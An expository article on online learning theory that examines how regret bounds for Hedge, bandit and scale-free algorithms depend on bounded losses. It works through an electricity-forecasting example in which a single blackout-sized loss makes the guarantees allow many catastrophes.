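# Regret bounds and losses with no ceiling: what the bounded-loss assumption leaves out

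## What does a regret bound promise, and where does it assume bounded losses?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies sequential decisions. In each round, a learner picks an action and observes the result. There is no separate training period, so every round counts. The standard guarantee is a regret bound, a theorem that limits how much worse the learner can do in total than if it had followed the best fixed strategy throughout. Such theorems exist for choosing advertisements, routing network traffic and combining forecasts, among other problems. Nearly all of them assume that the loss in a single round cannot exceed some fixed amount. This assumption is more reasonable for an advertisement that nobody clicks than for a surgical robot, and one has to look at the proofs to see how much the bounds depend on it.

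### The game and the yardstick

An electricity company has to forecast tomorrow's consumption every day, and it owns ten forecasting models. One does well in winter, another on public holidays, and nobody knows which will do best over the coming years. Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, worked on a problem of this kind with Slovakian and French data. In the vocabulary of the field each model is an expert and each forecast is a round. With $N$ experts, a round goes like this:

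1. The learner gives each expert a probability and draws one expert to follow.
2. The day passes, and each expert $i$ turns out to have a loss $\ell_t(i)$, a number for how bad its forecast was.
3. The learner pays the loss of the expert it followed, and sees the losses of all $N$.

(The company could also blend the ten forecasts, with the probabilities as weights. For a convex loss such as the squared error, the blend never does worse than the weighted average of the ten losses, so the same guarantees carry over.)

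After $T$ rounds, one expert has the smallest total loss. That expert is the comparator, and the learner's regret is the gap between the two totals:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i_t)-\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i),$$

where $i_t$ is the expert the learner follows in round $t$. Average regret is $R_T/T$. If total regret grows more slowly than $T$, which is what "sublinear" means, average regret shrinks to zero, and in the long run the learner does as well per round as the best expert without ever having known which one that was. Because the learner draws at random, the bounds below concern its expected regret.

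The definition of regret doesn't specify how the losses are generated. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, illustrates this with a game in which a player tries to guess a number between 0 and 1 each round, and the loss is the squared error. If the numbers come from a fixed distribution, the best guess is the mean, so it is natural to measure the player's extra loss compared with someone who knows that mean. Orabona rewrites this benchmark as the loss of the best single guess in hindsight, which makes sense for any sequence of numbers, so he drops the distribution. An opponent may now choose the numbers to make the player do badly, even after seeing the guess, and a player who always guesses the average of the past numbers still has regret of at most $4+4\ln T$ over $T$ rounds.

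This works because regret is relative. A cold snap that throws off all ten electricity models raises the learner's loss and the best expert's loss by similar amounts, so the difference between them hardly changes. But if all ten models are bad, a learner with no regret is bad too, and a disaster that hits all ten equally cancels out of the regret. According to Orabona, Leonard Savage introduced the quantity in 1951 but disliked the name "regret", which seemed to him "charged with emotion".

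### Hedge, and the step where the range comes in

The obvious strategy, following whichever expert has the lowest total loss so far, can fail badly. In one of Orabona's examples, the player picks a point between −1 and 1, and the losses alternate so that the point with the lowest total so far is always the wrong choice for the next round. The strategy then has a loss of 1 in every round after the first, while staying at 0 has no loss, so regret grows linearly with $T$.

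The Hedge algorithm, also known as exponential weights, avoids this by shifting its trust gradually:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, follow expert $i$ with probability $p_t(i)$, its weight divided by the sum of all weights.
3. When the losses come in, multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)}$.

An expert with total loss $L$ has weight $e^{-\eta L}$, where $\eta$ (eta) is the learning rate. The weight shrinks exponentially as the loss grows but never reaches zero.

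Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, proves the regret bound for the case where an opponent chooses all the losses before the game starts. The proof tracks $W_t$, the sum of all weights after round $t$. This sum is at least as large as its largest term, so $W_T\ge e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is the best expert's total loss. The total weight therefore cannot fall far if at least one expert has a small total loss.

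On the other hand, the total weight has to fall whenever the learner does badly. From one round to the next it changes by the factor

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)},$$

which is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$, with $X$ standing for the loss the learner is about to pay. Here the proof needs Hoeffding's lemma, a general fact about random quantities that stay within an interval. If $X$ lies in an interval of width $M$, then

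$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta X}\right]\le e^{-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[X]+\eta^2M^2/8}.$$

Multiply these factors over all $T$ rounds, starting from $W_0=N$, and the result is $W_T\le N e^{-\eta L_H+\eta^2TM^2/8}$, where $L_H$ is Hedge's expected total loss. Putting the floor and the ceiling on $W_T$ together, taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$L_H-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\,TM^2}{8}.$$

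The first term is the cost of not knowing at the start which expert is best, and a faster learning rate reduces it. The second is the cost of overreacting to single rounds, and a faster learning rate increases it. The sum is smallest at $\eta=\frac1M\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, where the two terms are equal and

$$L_H-L^*\;\le\;M\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For ten experts, 10,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, the bound is about 107, or 0.011 a round. At one forecast a day, 10,000 rounds take about 27 years. Over that time, the company's average daily loss would exceed that of the best model by at most about a hundredth of the worst possible daily error. The learning rate is about 0.043, so a loss of 1 reduces an expert's weight by about 4%. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts, reaching only 186 for 1,000 experts.

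No algorithm can guarantee much lower regret. Seldin gives the standard argument, in which a fair coin flip sets each loss to 0 or 1. Every algorithm then has an expected loss of $T/2$, while the best of the $N$ experts ends up lower by about $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ when $N$ and $T$ are large. If the learner does not know $T$ in advance, it can use a version of Hedge that Seldin describes, with a decreasing learning rate and a bound larger by only a factor of $\sqrt2$. Devaine and colleagues prove a bound with the same formula for experts that are inactive in some rounds, and observe that the loss range is not always known in advance either.

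Everything in the proof except Hoeffding's lemma works for losses of any size. The lemma needs an interval with two ends because its proof uses the straight line that joins the exponential curve's values at $a$ and $b$. Between those points the curve lies below the line, so replacing the curve with the line gives an upper bound on the average that depends only on the mean of $X$ and the two end-points. A second-order Taylor expansion then produces the factor 1/8. Only the interval's width matters, not its position, so $M$ is a range of losses rather than a ceiling in the strict sense.

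Seldin also has a cruder argument that puts off the assumption by one line. For losses that are merely non-negative, Hedge's expected regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)^2,$$

with no upper limit on the losses anywhere. The limit arrives when Seldin replaces each squared loss by 1. If he did not, the inequality would still be true, but nobody could work out its value before the game was over. And the squares are unforgiving: an expert with probability 0.001 and a loss of 1,000 adds as much to the double sum as a thousand rounds in which every expert loses 1. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) puts the condition on the learning rate instead, requiring $\eta$ times the size of any loss to be at most 1. For a given $\eta$ this is again a ceiling on losses, at $1/\eta$.

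In the electricity problem, the bound on losses has a physical basis, since consumption is limited. Devaine and colleagues assume that consumption lies between 0 and a bound $B$, and that the experts know $B$ and keep their forecasts below it, so a squared error cannot exceed $B^2$. They also treat the percentage error as bounded, but this strictly requires consumption to stay well away from zero, because the error is divided by consumption. Consumption on a national grid nearly always stays that high, and a total blackout would be the exception.

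### The same assumption in other settings

In online convex optimisation, the learner picks a point from a convex set, such as the coefficients of a linear model, and the loss is a convex function of that point. Online gradient descent takes a small step downhill after every round. Orabona shows that its regret is at most $DL\sqrt T$, where $D$ is the diameter of the set and $L$ is the steepest slope any loss function can have. The product $DL$ plays the role of $M$, even though neither factor is a loss, because no single round can add more than $DL$ to the regret.

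Orabona writes that a bounded set is unrealistic in most machine learning applications, but that the problem is hopeless without some restriction on the losses. He considers it reasonable to restrict the loss functions because people usually have some say in which ones they use. One of his examples is a forecaster of opening share prices who uses the Huber loss, which grows in proportion to the size of large errors rather than to their square. Its slope then stays bounded as long as the input prices do. This is a fair defence when an engineer is choosing a training objective, but it does not apply to a loss that represents harm, because the choice of function does not change the size of the harm.

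In a bandit problem, the learner chooses among $K$ arms and sees only the loss of the arm it chose. When an opponent sets the losses, the EXP3 algorithm runs Hedge on estimates. It divides the observed loss by the probability of having chosen that arm, and enters zero for the other arms. The estimates are right on average but can be as large as $M/p$ for an arm of probability $p$, which rules out Hoeffding's lemma. The cruder bound with squared losses still applies. Its expected double sum is at most $KM^2$ per round, and tuning $\eta$ as before gives a regret of at most $M\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$. For ten arms, 10,000 rounds and $M=1$, this bound is about 679, compared with 107 for a learner who sees every arm's loss.

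If instead each arm gives a random reward from a fixed distribution, the usual assumption is that rewards are either bounded or "sub-Gaussian". In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) define a random quantity $Z$ as $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian if $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda(Z-\mathbb{E}Z)}]\le e^{\sigma^2\lambda^2/2}$ for every $\lambda$. By Hoeffding's lemma, any quantity with range $M$ satisfies this with $\sigma=M/2$. So does a normal distribution with that standard deviation, even though it has no largest value. The condition therefore allows huge losses, but they must be at least as rare as under a normal distribution.

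Bounded losses are not enough in reinforcement learning, because an action also changes the situation the learner faces next. Even with a ceiling on the loss per round, the learner can enter a state from which only bad rounds follow. Liaw and Plaut name the two usual remedies. Either the environment resets at the start of each "episode", or the learner can get from any state to any other.

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

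"Bounded losses" can mean that the learner knows the range of the losses. Plain Hedge needs to know it because $M$ appears in the formula for $\eta$. Orabona and Pál (2015), in *Scale-Free Algorithms for Online Linear Optimization*, point out that the assumed bound is "often disguised as the learning rate", so a user who sets a learning rate has assumed a loss range whether or not they realise it. If losses exceed that range, the guarantee no longer holds, and an opponent can make the regret of an algorithm that has committed to a bound arbitrarily large. *Lipschitz Adaptivity with Multiple Learning Rates in Online Learning* (2019) also notes that a wrong value can make such methods fail completely.

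"Bounded losses" can also mean that a range exists but the learner does not know it. Orabona and Pál design algorithms for this case whose regret is proportional to the scale of the losses that occur. Almost any sequence of losses meets this condition, because any finite list of finite losses has a largest member. But nobody can calculate the bound until the largest loss has occurred.

A finite-moment condition allows losses with no maximum. It requires that the losses are random and that the average of some power of them is finite. For example, suppose a loss exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-a}$, for $x$ above 1. At $a=3$ its mean and variance are both finite. At $a=1.5$ the mean is 3 and the variance is infinite, though lower moments, such as the one of order 1.4, are still finite. Relying on moments also gives up part of what made regret attractive, because the losses must now come from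 probability distributions and can no longer be an arbitrary sequence.

The weakest condition is a finite expected loss. In the same example, the expected loss is finite for every $a$ above 1 but infinite at $a=1$, because the tail is too heavy.

### Why bounded losses license trying everything

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable, and essentially work by trying all possible behaviours to see which do well. If the loss in each round is at most $M$, one mistake adds at most $M/T$ to the average regret over $T$ rounds, so the contribution of any fixed number of mistakes goes to zero as $T$ grows. A learner judged by its long-run average can therefore find out what an action does by trying it.

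UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that Seldin analyses for rewards between 0 and 1, plays every arm once and then always plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty. For an arm whose mean reward is 0.5 below the best, Seldin's analysis allows up to about 225 plays in 10,000 rounds. This is an excellent result for choosing advertisements. If the arms were drugs and the reward were a patient's survival, 225 plays of that arm would mean about 112 extra deaths in expectation, and the trial would still satisfy the bound.

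Liaw and Plaut add that this reasoning doesn't require a ceiling on rewards in bandit problems. A bound on the expected reward is enough, because it also bounds the expected regret of any one action. They count even heavy-tailed bandits, in which extreme losses are common, as recoverable. They show that without a bound on the expected reward, a single exploratory action can have infinite expected regret.

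The observation fits bandit learners, which have to try an arm to learn about it, better than it fits Hedge, which sees every expert's loss each day whether or not it follows that expert. But Hedge also starts by giving each of the $N$ experts the same chance, including the reckless ones. And when losses run from 0 to 1, a guarantee that regret is at most 107 still allows Hedge 107 more losses of 1, the worst possible, than the best expert has.

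It is also slightly generous to call a mistake "recoverable" because its loss is bounded. Later rounds dilute the loss in the average, but the mistake's effects in the world may remain. This issue doesn't arise in the standard expert and bandit games, because the regret calculation scores the comparator on the same sequence of rounds as the learner, as if the learner's mistakes had no lasting effects. Reinforcement learning needs an explicit assumption to rule out such effects, such as resets or states that can always be reached again. A finite expected loss guarantees even less, since the damage from an action on a particular day can still be any size.

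Plaut and colleagues conclude that sublinear regret is the wrong target where mistakes may be irreparable, since it allows any number of them as long as the average regret per round goes to zero. They ask for subconstant regret, where the total must go to zero as the run gets longer. Their objection is strongest when $M$ is large, because a larger loss takes more rounds to average out. After a million rounds, a mistake as bad as a million ordinary ones still adds as much to the average as an ordinary mistake in every round.

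## What happens to a regret bound when one possible loss is catastrophe-sized?

Suppose that an everyday forecasting error costs the electricity company 1, while a forecast bad enough to black out the whole country costs 1,000,000. The company still has ten models and 10,000 days, so $N=10$, $T=10{,}000$ and $M=1{,}000{,}000$. The Hedge bound still holds, since its proof works for any finite loss range, but the factor $M$ in front of it now matters a great deal:

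$$M\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}\;\approx\;1{,}000{,}000\times 107\;=\;107\text{ million ordinary losses}.$$

### Room for 107 blackouts

When losses ran from 0 to 1, the same formula gave 107. Since a blackout is a loss of a million, the new bound allows about 107 more blackouts than the best model would have caused, or one every three months for 27 years. (This is an expected number, like the other regret figures below.) The severity of a blackout doesn't change how many the bound allows. If a blackout were a loss of a billion, the bound would be a thousand times larger and would still allow about 107 extra blackouts.

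Average regret still goes to zero, but only over a very large number of rounds. The bound guarantees an average below one ordinary loss only when $M\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}<1$, so $T$ must exceed $M^2\ln N/2$, or about 1.15 trillion rounds. Over that many rounds, the bound allows 1.15 million blackouts. Reaching that point takes 3.2 billion years at one forecast a day, or about 36,000 years at one decision a second. The required time grows with the square of $M$, so a catastrophe ten times as bad takes a hundred times as long to average out.

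A large $M$ also makes Hedge worse at handling ordinary losses. The learning rate that minimises the bound has $M$ in the denominator, so raising $M$ from 1 to a million cuts it from 0.043 to 0.000000043, and Hedge hardly reacts to a loss of 1. If nine of the models made an ordinary error every day, the tenth never erred, and no model ever caused a blackout, then after 10,000 days Hedge would follow the perfect model with a probability of 10.004%, up from 10% at the start. It would have incurred about 9,000 ordinary losses, while a version tuned for losses up to 1 would have incurred at most 107.

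### Two meanings of "vacuous"

In learning theory, "vacuous" usually describes a bound that rules nothing out. *Scale-Free Online Learning* (Orabona and Pál, 2016) uses the word for regret bounds that become infinite when the learner's set of possible choices is unlimited. The Hedge bound of 107 million is not vacuous in the usual sense, because it rules out most of the regret that is possible in the expert game. Regret there can never exceed $MT$, the regret of a learner that causes a blackout every day while some model causes none. Here $MT$ is 10 billion, and the Hedge bound is about 1% of it. This percentage is the same for any $M$, because both quantities are proportional to $M$. With ten experts, the Hedge bound is below $MT$ from the second round onwards.

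If the company forgot to change the learning rate, its bound would be vacuous in this sense. With the old rate of 0.043 and the new $M$, the general formula for Hedge's regret gives a bound of about 54 trillion, more than 5,000 times the regret of the worst possible learner.

The company, however, wants to know whether there will be a blackout. A regret of at most 107 million is compatible with no blackouts and with a hundred of them, so the bound is useless for this purpose, even though it is mathematically nontrivial. It could rule out a single extra blackout only if it were smaller than $M$, which would require $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ to be below 1. For ten experts, this quantity is already 1.07 when $T=1$.

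### No algorithm gets rid of the factor M

*Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, 2008) sharpens the bound somewhat by replacing $M\sqrt T$ with the square root of the sum of the squared daily gaps between the best and the worst expert. If the choice of model could cause a blackout on only 100 of the 10,000 days, the bound shrinks by a factor of about ten, ignoring constants. This helps a company whose grid is rarely under strain, but even one dangerous day makes the square root at least $M$.

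A simple game shows that one dangerous day is enough to defeat every algorithm:

1. There are two experts, and neither has any loss until the last round.
2. In the last round, a fair coin decides which of them gets a loss of $M$. The other gets zero.

The quiet rounds contain no information about the coin, so adding more of them would not help the learner choose. If it follows the first expert with probability $p$, its expected loss is $pM/2+(1-p)M/2=M/2$ for every $p$. One expert finishes with a total loss of zero, so the learner's expected regret is $M/2$, or half a million ordinary losses. With ten experts, the opponent can pick one at random and give the other nine a loss of $M$, which raises the expected regret to $0.9M$.

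Orabona and Pál prove a much more general result. For any algorithm and any list of loss sizes, one for each round, there is a sequence of losses with those sizes on which the algorithm's regret is at least a constant times the square root of the sum of the squared sizes. The constant depends only on how far apart the learner's options are. For 9,999 losses of size 1 and one of size 1,000,000, that square root is 1,000,000.005, so the losses of size 1 contribute almost nothing.

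For catastrophes that can happen on any day, Seldin's coin-flip argument carries over with $M$ in place of 1, but it requires a large number of experts, and ten is not a large number. Orabona and Pál (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning with Expert Advice*, give an inequality that holds for any number of experts. For every algorithm, some sequence of losses makes its regret at least half the expected maximum of $N$ independent random walks of $T$ steps. For ten walks of 10,000 steps, half the expected maximum is about 77. Their simplified formula gives a negative number for ten experts, so lower bounds can be vacuous too. The best possible guarantee for the company therefore lies between 77 and 107 blackouts.

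### If one expert never causes a catastrophe

One weakness of these lower bounds is that they rely on models nobody would use to run a power grid. In the coin-flip game, every model causes a blackout on about half of all days, and even the best of the ten causes about 4,900 in total. The company can reasonably expect at least one of its models never to cause a blackout, and if it is right, the guarantee is much stronger.

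The improvement comes from small-loss bounds, which depend on the total loss $L^*$ of the best expert instead of the number of rounds. Abernethy, Warmuth and Yellin, in *Optimal Strategies from Random Walks*, give a version with explicit constants, which they credit to Freund and Schapire. Rescaled to losses between 0 and $M$, it becomes

$$R_T\;\le\;\sqrt{2ML^*\ln N}+M\ln N.$$

The algorithm is again Hedge, but with a learning rate that depends on $L^*$. If $\beta$ is the factor by which one catastrophe reduces an expert's weight, and the best expert causes at most $k$ catastrophes and has no other losses, the learner's total loss is at most

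$$M\,\frac{\ln N+k\ln(1/\beta)}{1-\beta}.$$

The term with $k$ comes from penalizing the best expert for its own catastrophes. If the best expert has none, $\beta$ can be arbitrarily small, so that an expert loses almost all its influence after its first catastrophe. The bound then approaches $M\ln N$, which is 2.3 blackouts for ten models.

A model that is flawless in this sense may still make everyday mistakes. Suppose the best model never causes a blackout but makes an ordinary error on half of the days, so that $L^*=5{,}000$. The first term of the small-loss bound is then about 152,000 and the second about 2.3 million, for a total equal to the loss from 2.45 blackouts. Researchers often treat a term like $M\ln N$ as "lower-order" because it doesn't grow with $T$, but here it is fifteen times the size of the first term. Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025), in *When Lower-Order Terms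 Dominate*, found that such terms can also dominate when losses are random and occasionally huge.

More refined bounds don't remove the term either. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues have an algorithm whose regret bound depends on the sum of the best expert's squared losses. In the same example, the bound is the larger of $2\sqrt{5{,}000\ln 10}$ and $4M\ln 10$. The first is about 215 ordinary losses, which would be an excellent result, but the second is larger, at about nine blackouts, so it sets the bound.

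Still, two or three extra blackouts are far better than 107, and the number no longer grows with time. If the best model has no losses at all, average regret is guaranteed to fall below one ordinary loss after 2.3 million rounds instead of 1.15 trillion. To set the learning rate, the company must either know roughly how small $L^*$ is or restart the algorithm with a new guess whenever the old one fails, which makes the bound somewhat larger. The number of extra blackouts the bound allows also rises quickly if the best model is imperfect. It is about 4.4 if the best model causes one blackout, 9 if it causes ten, and 24 if it causes a hundred. Once the best model causes about 2,400 blackouts, the small-loss bound is no better than the original one.

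### Halving

An even simpler algorithm works for yes-or-no questions. Suppose every model predicts each day whether demand will exceed capacity, and acting on a wrong answer always causes a blackout. The halving algorithm, which *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) traces to Nick Littlestone's 1988 work, follows the majority of the models that have never been wrong. As *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) explains, every mistake by the learner removes at least half of the remaining models, because the majority was wrong. After $m$ mistakes, at most $N/2^m$ models are left. A flawless model is never removed, so at least one is left and $m$ cannot exceed $\log_2N$. For ten models this is 3.3, so the company has at most three blackouts, however long it operates.

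This bound grows very slowly with the number of experts. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) gives thresholds as an example of a class on which the algorithm also runs fast. With a million candidates for the highest safe dose of a drug, halving makes at most 19 mistakes about whether a given dose is safe, but some of those mistakes may be overdoses.

The guarantee also depends on people not reacting to the predictions. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* shows that if applicants can change their features to get a better decision from a classifier, the ordinary halving algorithm can make infinitely many mistakes even when one of the experts is perfect.

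A learner that randomizes its answers can roughly halve its expected number of mistakes. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) determines the lowest achievable expected number exactly. An opponent asks questions that split the remaining experts as evenly as possible and decides each correct answer with a fair coin. Whatever the learner does, it has a 50% chance of being wrong on each question, so its expected number of mistakes is half the number of questions. With ten experts, isolating the flawless one takes 3.25 such questions on average, which means about 1.6 expected mistakes. The minimum would be lower if the learner could say "I don't know" when the experts disagree, but in this game it has to answer.

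### Why the number stays above one

Back in the original game, where the learner follows one model each day, Abernethy and colleagues have worked out the exact optimum for losses of 0 or $M$. They describe the game as a gambler who spreads a dollar over $n$ events while a casino decides which of them lose. The gambler's best strategy is to bet on each event in proportion to its chance of being the last survivor if losses fell at random. His total loss is then the answer to the coupon collector's problem, a classic puzzle about how many random draws it takes to complete a set of cards, divided by $n$. For ten experts of which one is flawless, this comes to

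$$\frac1{10}+\frac19+\frac18+\dots+\frac12\;\approx\;1.93\text{ catastrophes},$$

after subtracting one because their game continues until the last survivor has lost as well.

The sum arises because the opponent makes the nine flawed models fail one at a time, in random order. When none of the ten models has failed, the learner is following the next one to fail with probability 1/10, then with probability 1/9, and so on to 1/2. It cannot improve these odds, because nothing distinguishes the models until they fail. With only two or three experts, the expected number of failures that hit the learner is below one (0.5 and 0.83, respectively). The two-expert case is the coin-flip game with a single dangerous day.

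If a single blackout would end the company, the expected number matters less than the chance of having any at all. The learner gets through all nine failures unharmed with probability

$$\frac9{10}\times\frac89\times\dots\times\frac12=\frac1{10}.$$

So even with a flawless model among the ten, any learner that has to follow one of them has a 90% chance of at least one blackout in this game. Picking one model at random on the first day and keeping it would give the same chance. With 1,000 models, the chance is 99.9%.

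Random failures in a real power grid can have the same effect as failures arranged by an opponent. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, study a case in which one expert always has zero loss, while each of the others independently has a huge loss $B$ with a small fixed probability in every round. They prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $B\ln N/128$ for some choice of the flawless expert, provided that the game is long enough for such losses to appear. With the company's numbers, this lower bound is only about 18,000 ordinary losses, or 0.018 blackouts, but the constant 1/128 is very conservative. If each flawed model causes a blackout once in a thousand days on average, nearly all of them will fail within 10,000 days. They will mostly fail one at a time and in random order, so the expected number of blackouts is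 again about 1.9.

According to Shibukawa and Ito, the problem is difficult because a loss proves that an expert is flawed, but a round without a loss doesn't distinguish the flawless expert from the others. The company can at least see which of the nine other models would have caused a blackout, but a bandit learner would have to suffer a blackout to find out that a model is flawed. If it switched to a new model after each blackout, it would have an average of 4.5 blackouts before reaching the flawless model.

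## Can a learner cope with a loss range it does not know in advance?

So far we have assumed that the electricity company knows what a blackout costs. If it doesn't, it has to guess $M$ to set Hedge's learning rate. If the guess is far too high, Hedge hardly learns from ordinary errors, just as when $M$ is truly large.

A guess that is far too low is worse. A loss well above the guess wipes out nearly all of an expert's weight at once, so Hedge ends up following the current leader. Suppose the company assumes losses of at most 1, but they actually reach 1,000, and the ten models fall into two groups of five. On the first day, each model in the first group loses 500. After that, the groups take turns losing 1,000 per model, starting with the second group. Hedge with a learning rate of 0.043 puts nearly all its probability on whichever group is about to lose. After 10,000 days, Hedge has lost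 about 10 million and each model only about 5 million, a regret of about 5 million. A learning rate set for losses up to 1,000 would have kept the regret to at most about 107,000.

### Restarting with a larger guess

The simplest remedy is to start again with a larger guess whenever a loss exceeds the old one. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues analyse this for an algorithm called prod, which multiplies an expert's weight by $1-\eta\ell$ instead of $e^{-\eta\ell}$. (Prod needs a sensible guess even to run, because a loss above $1/\eta$ would make a weight negative.) Their procedure goes like this:

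1. Guess the largest possible loss, and keep $\eta$ at or below one over twice the guess.
2. Run prod until a loss exceeds the guess.
3. Round that loss up to the next power of two, make this the new guess, and restart with equal weights.

A blackout that costs 1,000,000 would raise the guess to 1,048,576 in one step. If losses creep up instead, there may be many restarts, but they cost little in total. Each new guess is at least twice the previous one, so all the guesses together add up to less than twice the last, and the last is less than $2M$. The cost of each run and the unexpected loss that ends it are both proportional to a guess, so their sum is a constant times $M$. The regret is at most

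$$2\sqrt{Q\ln N}+12M(1+\ln N),$$

where $M$ is the largest loss that occurs and $Q$ is an upper limit, fixed in advance, on the sum of the best expert's squared losses.

In the earlier example, the best model never causes a blackout but makes an ordinary error on half of the 10,000 days, so $Q=5{,}000$. When the company knew $M$, its bound was about nine blackouts. When it doesn't know $M$, the bound is about 40 blackouts if some model causes one. The main advantage of adapting to the range is that if no model ever causes a blackout, $M$ is 1 and the bound falls to about 254 ordinary losses. The version that knows $M$ would still have a bound of nine blackouts in that case, because its settings allow for blackouts whether or not any occur. If the company doesn't know $Q$ either, it can use further restarts, but the constant in front of the square root rises from 2 to 32.

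The drawback is that a restart throws away everything the algorithm has learned. If the first blackout comes after twenty years, all ten models have equal weights the next morning, including the one that caused it. Orabona and Pál's objection is more aesthetic. They write that doubling tricks "attempt to fix poorly designed algorithms". They also point out that the first guess has to come from the data, since otherwise the algorithm's choices depend on the unit in which the company measures losses.

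### Letting the losses set the learning rate

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also have a method without restarts. It is Hedge with a learning rate that changes every day:

$$\eta_t=\min\left\{\frac{1}{\widehat M_{t-1}},\;1.07\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{V_{t-1}}}\right\}.$$

Here $\widehat M_{t-1}$ is the largest gap between the best and the worst expert on any day so far, rounded up to a power of two. $V_{t-1}$ adds up, over the same days, the variance of the loss that the learner risked by drawing an expert at random. A day adds nothing to $V$ if all experts do equally well, or if the learner was already certain which expert to follow. With $M_t$ for the gap on day $t$ and $M$ for the largest gap, the regret is at most

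$$4\sqrt{V_T\ln N}+(4\ln N+6)M\;\le\;2\sqrt{\ln N\sum_{t=1}^{T}M_t^2}+(4\ln N+6)M.$$

If the choice of model could cause a blackout on each of the 10,000 days, this comes to about 319 blackouts, against 107 for a company that knows $M$. Not knowing the range therefore roughly triples the bound, though Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues say that a closer analysis would lower the leading constant somewhat. When only one day is dangerous, the formula gives about 18 blackouts, but at most one can occur, so the bound is vacuous.

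The results above concern expected regret. In a single run, bad luck in the random draws can make regret higher, but with probability at least $1-\delta$ the increase is at most on the order of $\sqrt{V_T\ln(T/\delta)}+M\ln(T/\delta)$. For 10,000 days and $\delta=0.01$, the second term alone is about the loss from 14 blackouts, ignoring constants.

AdaHedge, an algorithm from *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013), gets rid of the range altogether. In the proof for Hedge, the assumption of a range entered through Hoeffding's lemma, which limits the quantity

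$$\delta_t=\sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)+\frac{1}{\eta_t}\ln\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta_t\ell_t(i)}$$

to at most $\eta_t M^2/8$. This is the cost of overreacting in round $t$. But once the losses are in, nobody needs a limit on $\delta_t$, because the learner can simply calculate it. AdaHedge does so every round and sets

$$\eta_t=\frac{\ln N}{\delta_1+\dots+\delta_{t-1}}.$$

This keeps the two terms of Hedge's bound in balance, since $\ln N/\eta_t$ equals the total extra loss from overreaction so far. While that total is zero, the learning rate is infinite and AdaHedge follows the leader. Orseau and Hutter (2021), in *Isotuning With Applications To Scale-Free Online Learning*, extend this balancing to many other algorithms and call it isotuning. They prove that the resulting bound is at most twice the bound given by the best constant learning rate in hindsight, for the same observed quantities.

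A blackout still has a strong effect on AdaHedge. Suppose that after 5,000 ordinary days, models with half of the total probability cause one. That day's $\delta_t$ is about 500,000, and the learning rate falls to about 0.0000046. AdaHedge then uses the new rate to recalculate every model's weight from its total loss. The models that caused the blackout end up with about 1% of the weight of the others, which seems right. But among the others, a model that had erred on all 5,000 days now has 98% of the weight of a model that had never erred. The blackout has removed almost all the effect of nearly fourteen years of ordinary days, and at the new learning rate, further ordinary days will take centuries to change the weights much.

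### What "scale-free" means

If the company multiplies all its losses by 1,000, every $\delta_t$ also grows by a factor of 1,000 and every learning rate shrinks by the same factor. The products $\eta_t\ell_t(i)$ don't change, so AdaHedge makes the same choices. An algorithm with this property is called scale-free. The rule with $\widehat M_{t-1}$ is nearly scale-free, but it rounds to a power of two, so switching from euros to cents can change its choices slightly.

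Orabona and Pál carry the property over to online linear optimisation, the kind of online convex optimisation in which the loss is the inner product of the learner's point $w$ with a loss vector $\ell_t$. (The expert game is the case where $w$ is a list of probabilities.) Their algorithm SOLO FTRL chooses the point that minimises

$$\langle \ell_1+\dots+\ell_{t-1},\,w\rangle+R(w)\sqrt{\|\ell_1\|^2+\dots+\|\ell_{t-1}\|^2}.$$

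The first part is the total loss that $w$ would have had so far. $R$ penalizes extreme choices. Multiplying all losses by a constant multiplies both parts by that constant, so the lowest point does not move. AdaGrad, a popular method with a similar penalty, adds a fixed constant to the square root, so rescaling the losses can move its lowest point. On unbounded sets, its guarantee requires this constant to exceed every future loss.

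Let $S$ be the square root of the sum of the squared sizes of all $T$ loss vectors, and let $G$ be the size of the largest one. Against a comparator $u$, the regret of SOLO FTRL is at most

$$S\,R(u)+\frac{2.75\,S}{\lambda}+3.5\,G\,\min\left\{D,\;\frac{\sqrt{T-1}}{\lambda}\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how sharply the penalty curves and $D$ is the diameter of the set. On a bounded set, the last term is at most a fixed multiple of the largest loss. With the best choice of penalty, the whole bound for $N$ experts becomes $13.3\sqrt{\ln N\sum_t\|\ell_t\|^2}$. A second algorithm, AdaFTRL, which is a direct generalisation of AdaHedge, has 5.3 in place of 13.3.

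Theorists rarely care about such constants, but for the company they affect how many blackouts the bounds allow. If a blackout is possible every day, SOLO FTRL's bound allows 2,018 blackouts and AdaFTRL's allows 804. No algorithm can avoid the square root, because Orabona and Pál's lower bound applies whether or not the algorithm knows the range.

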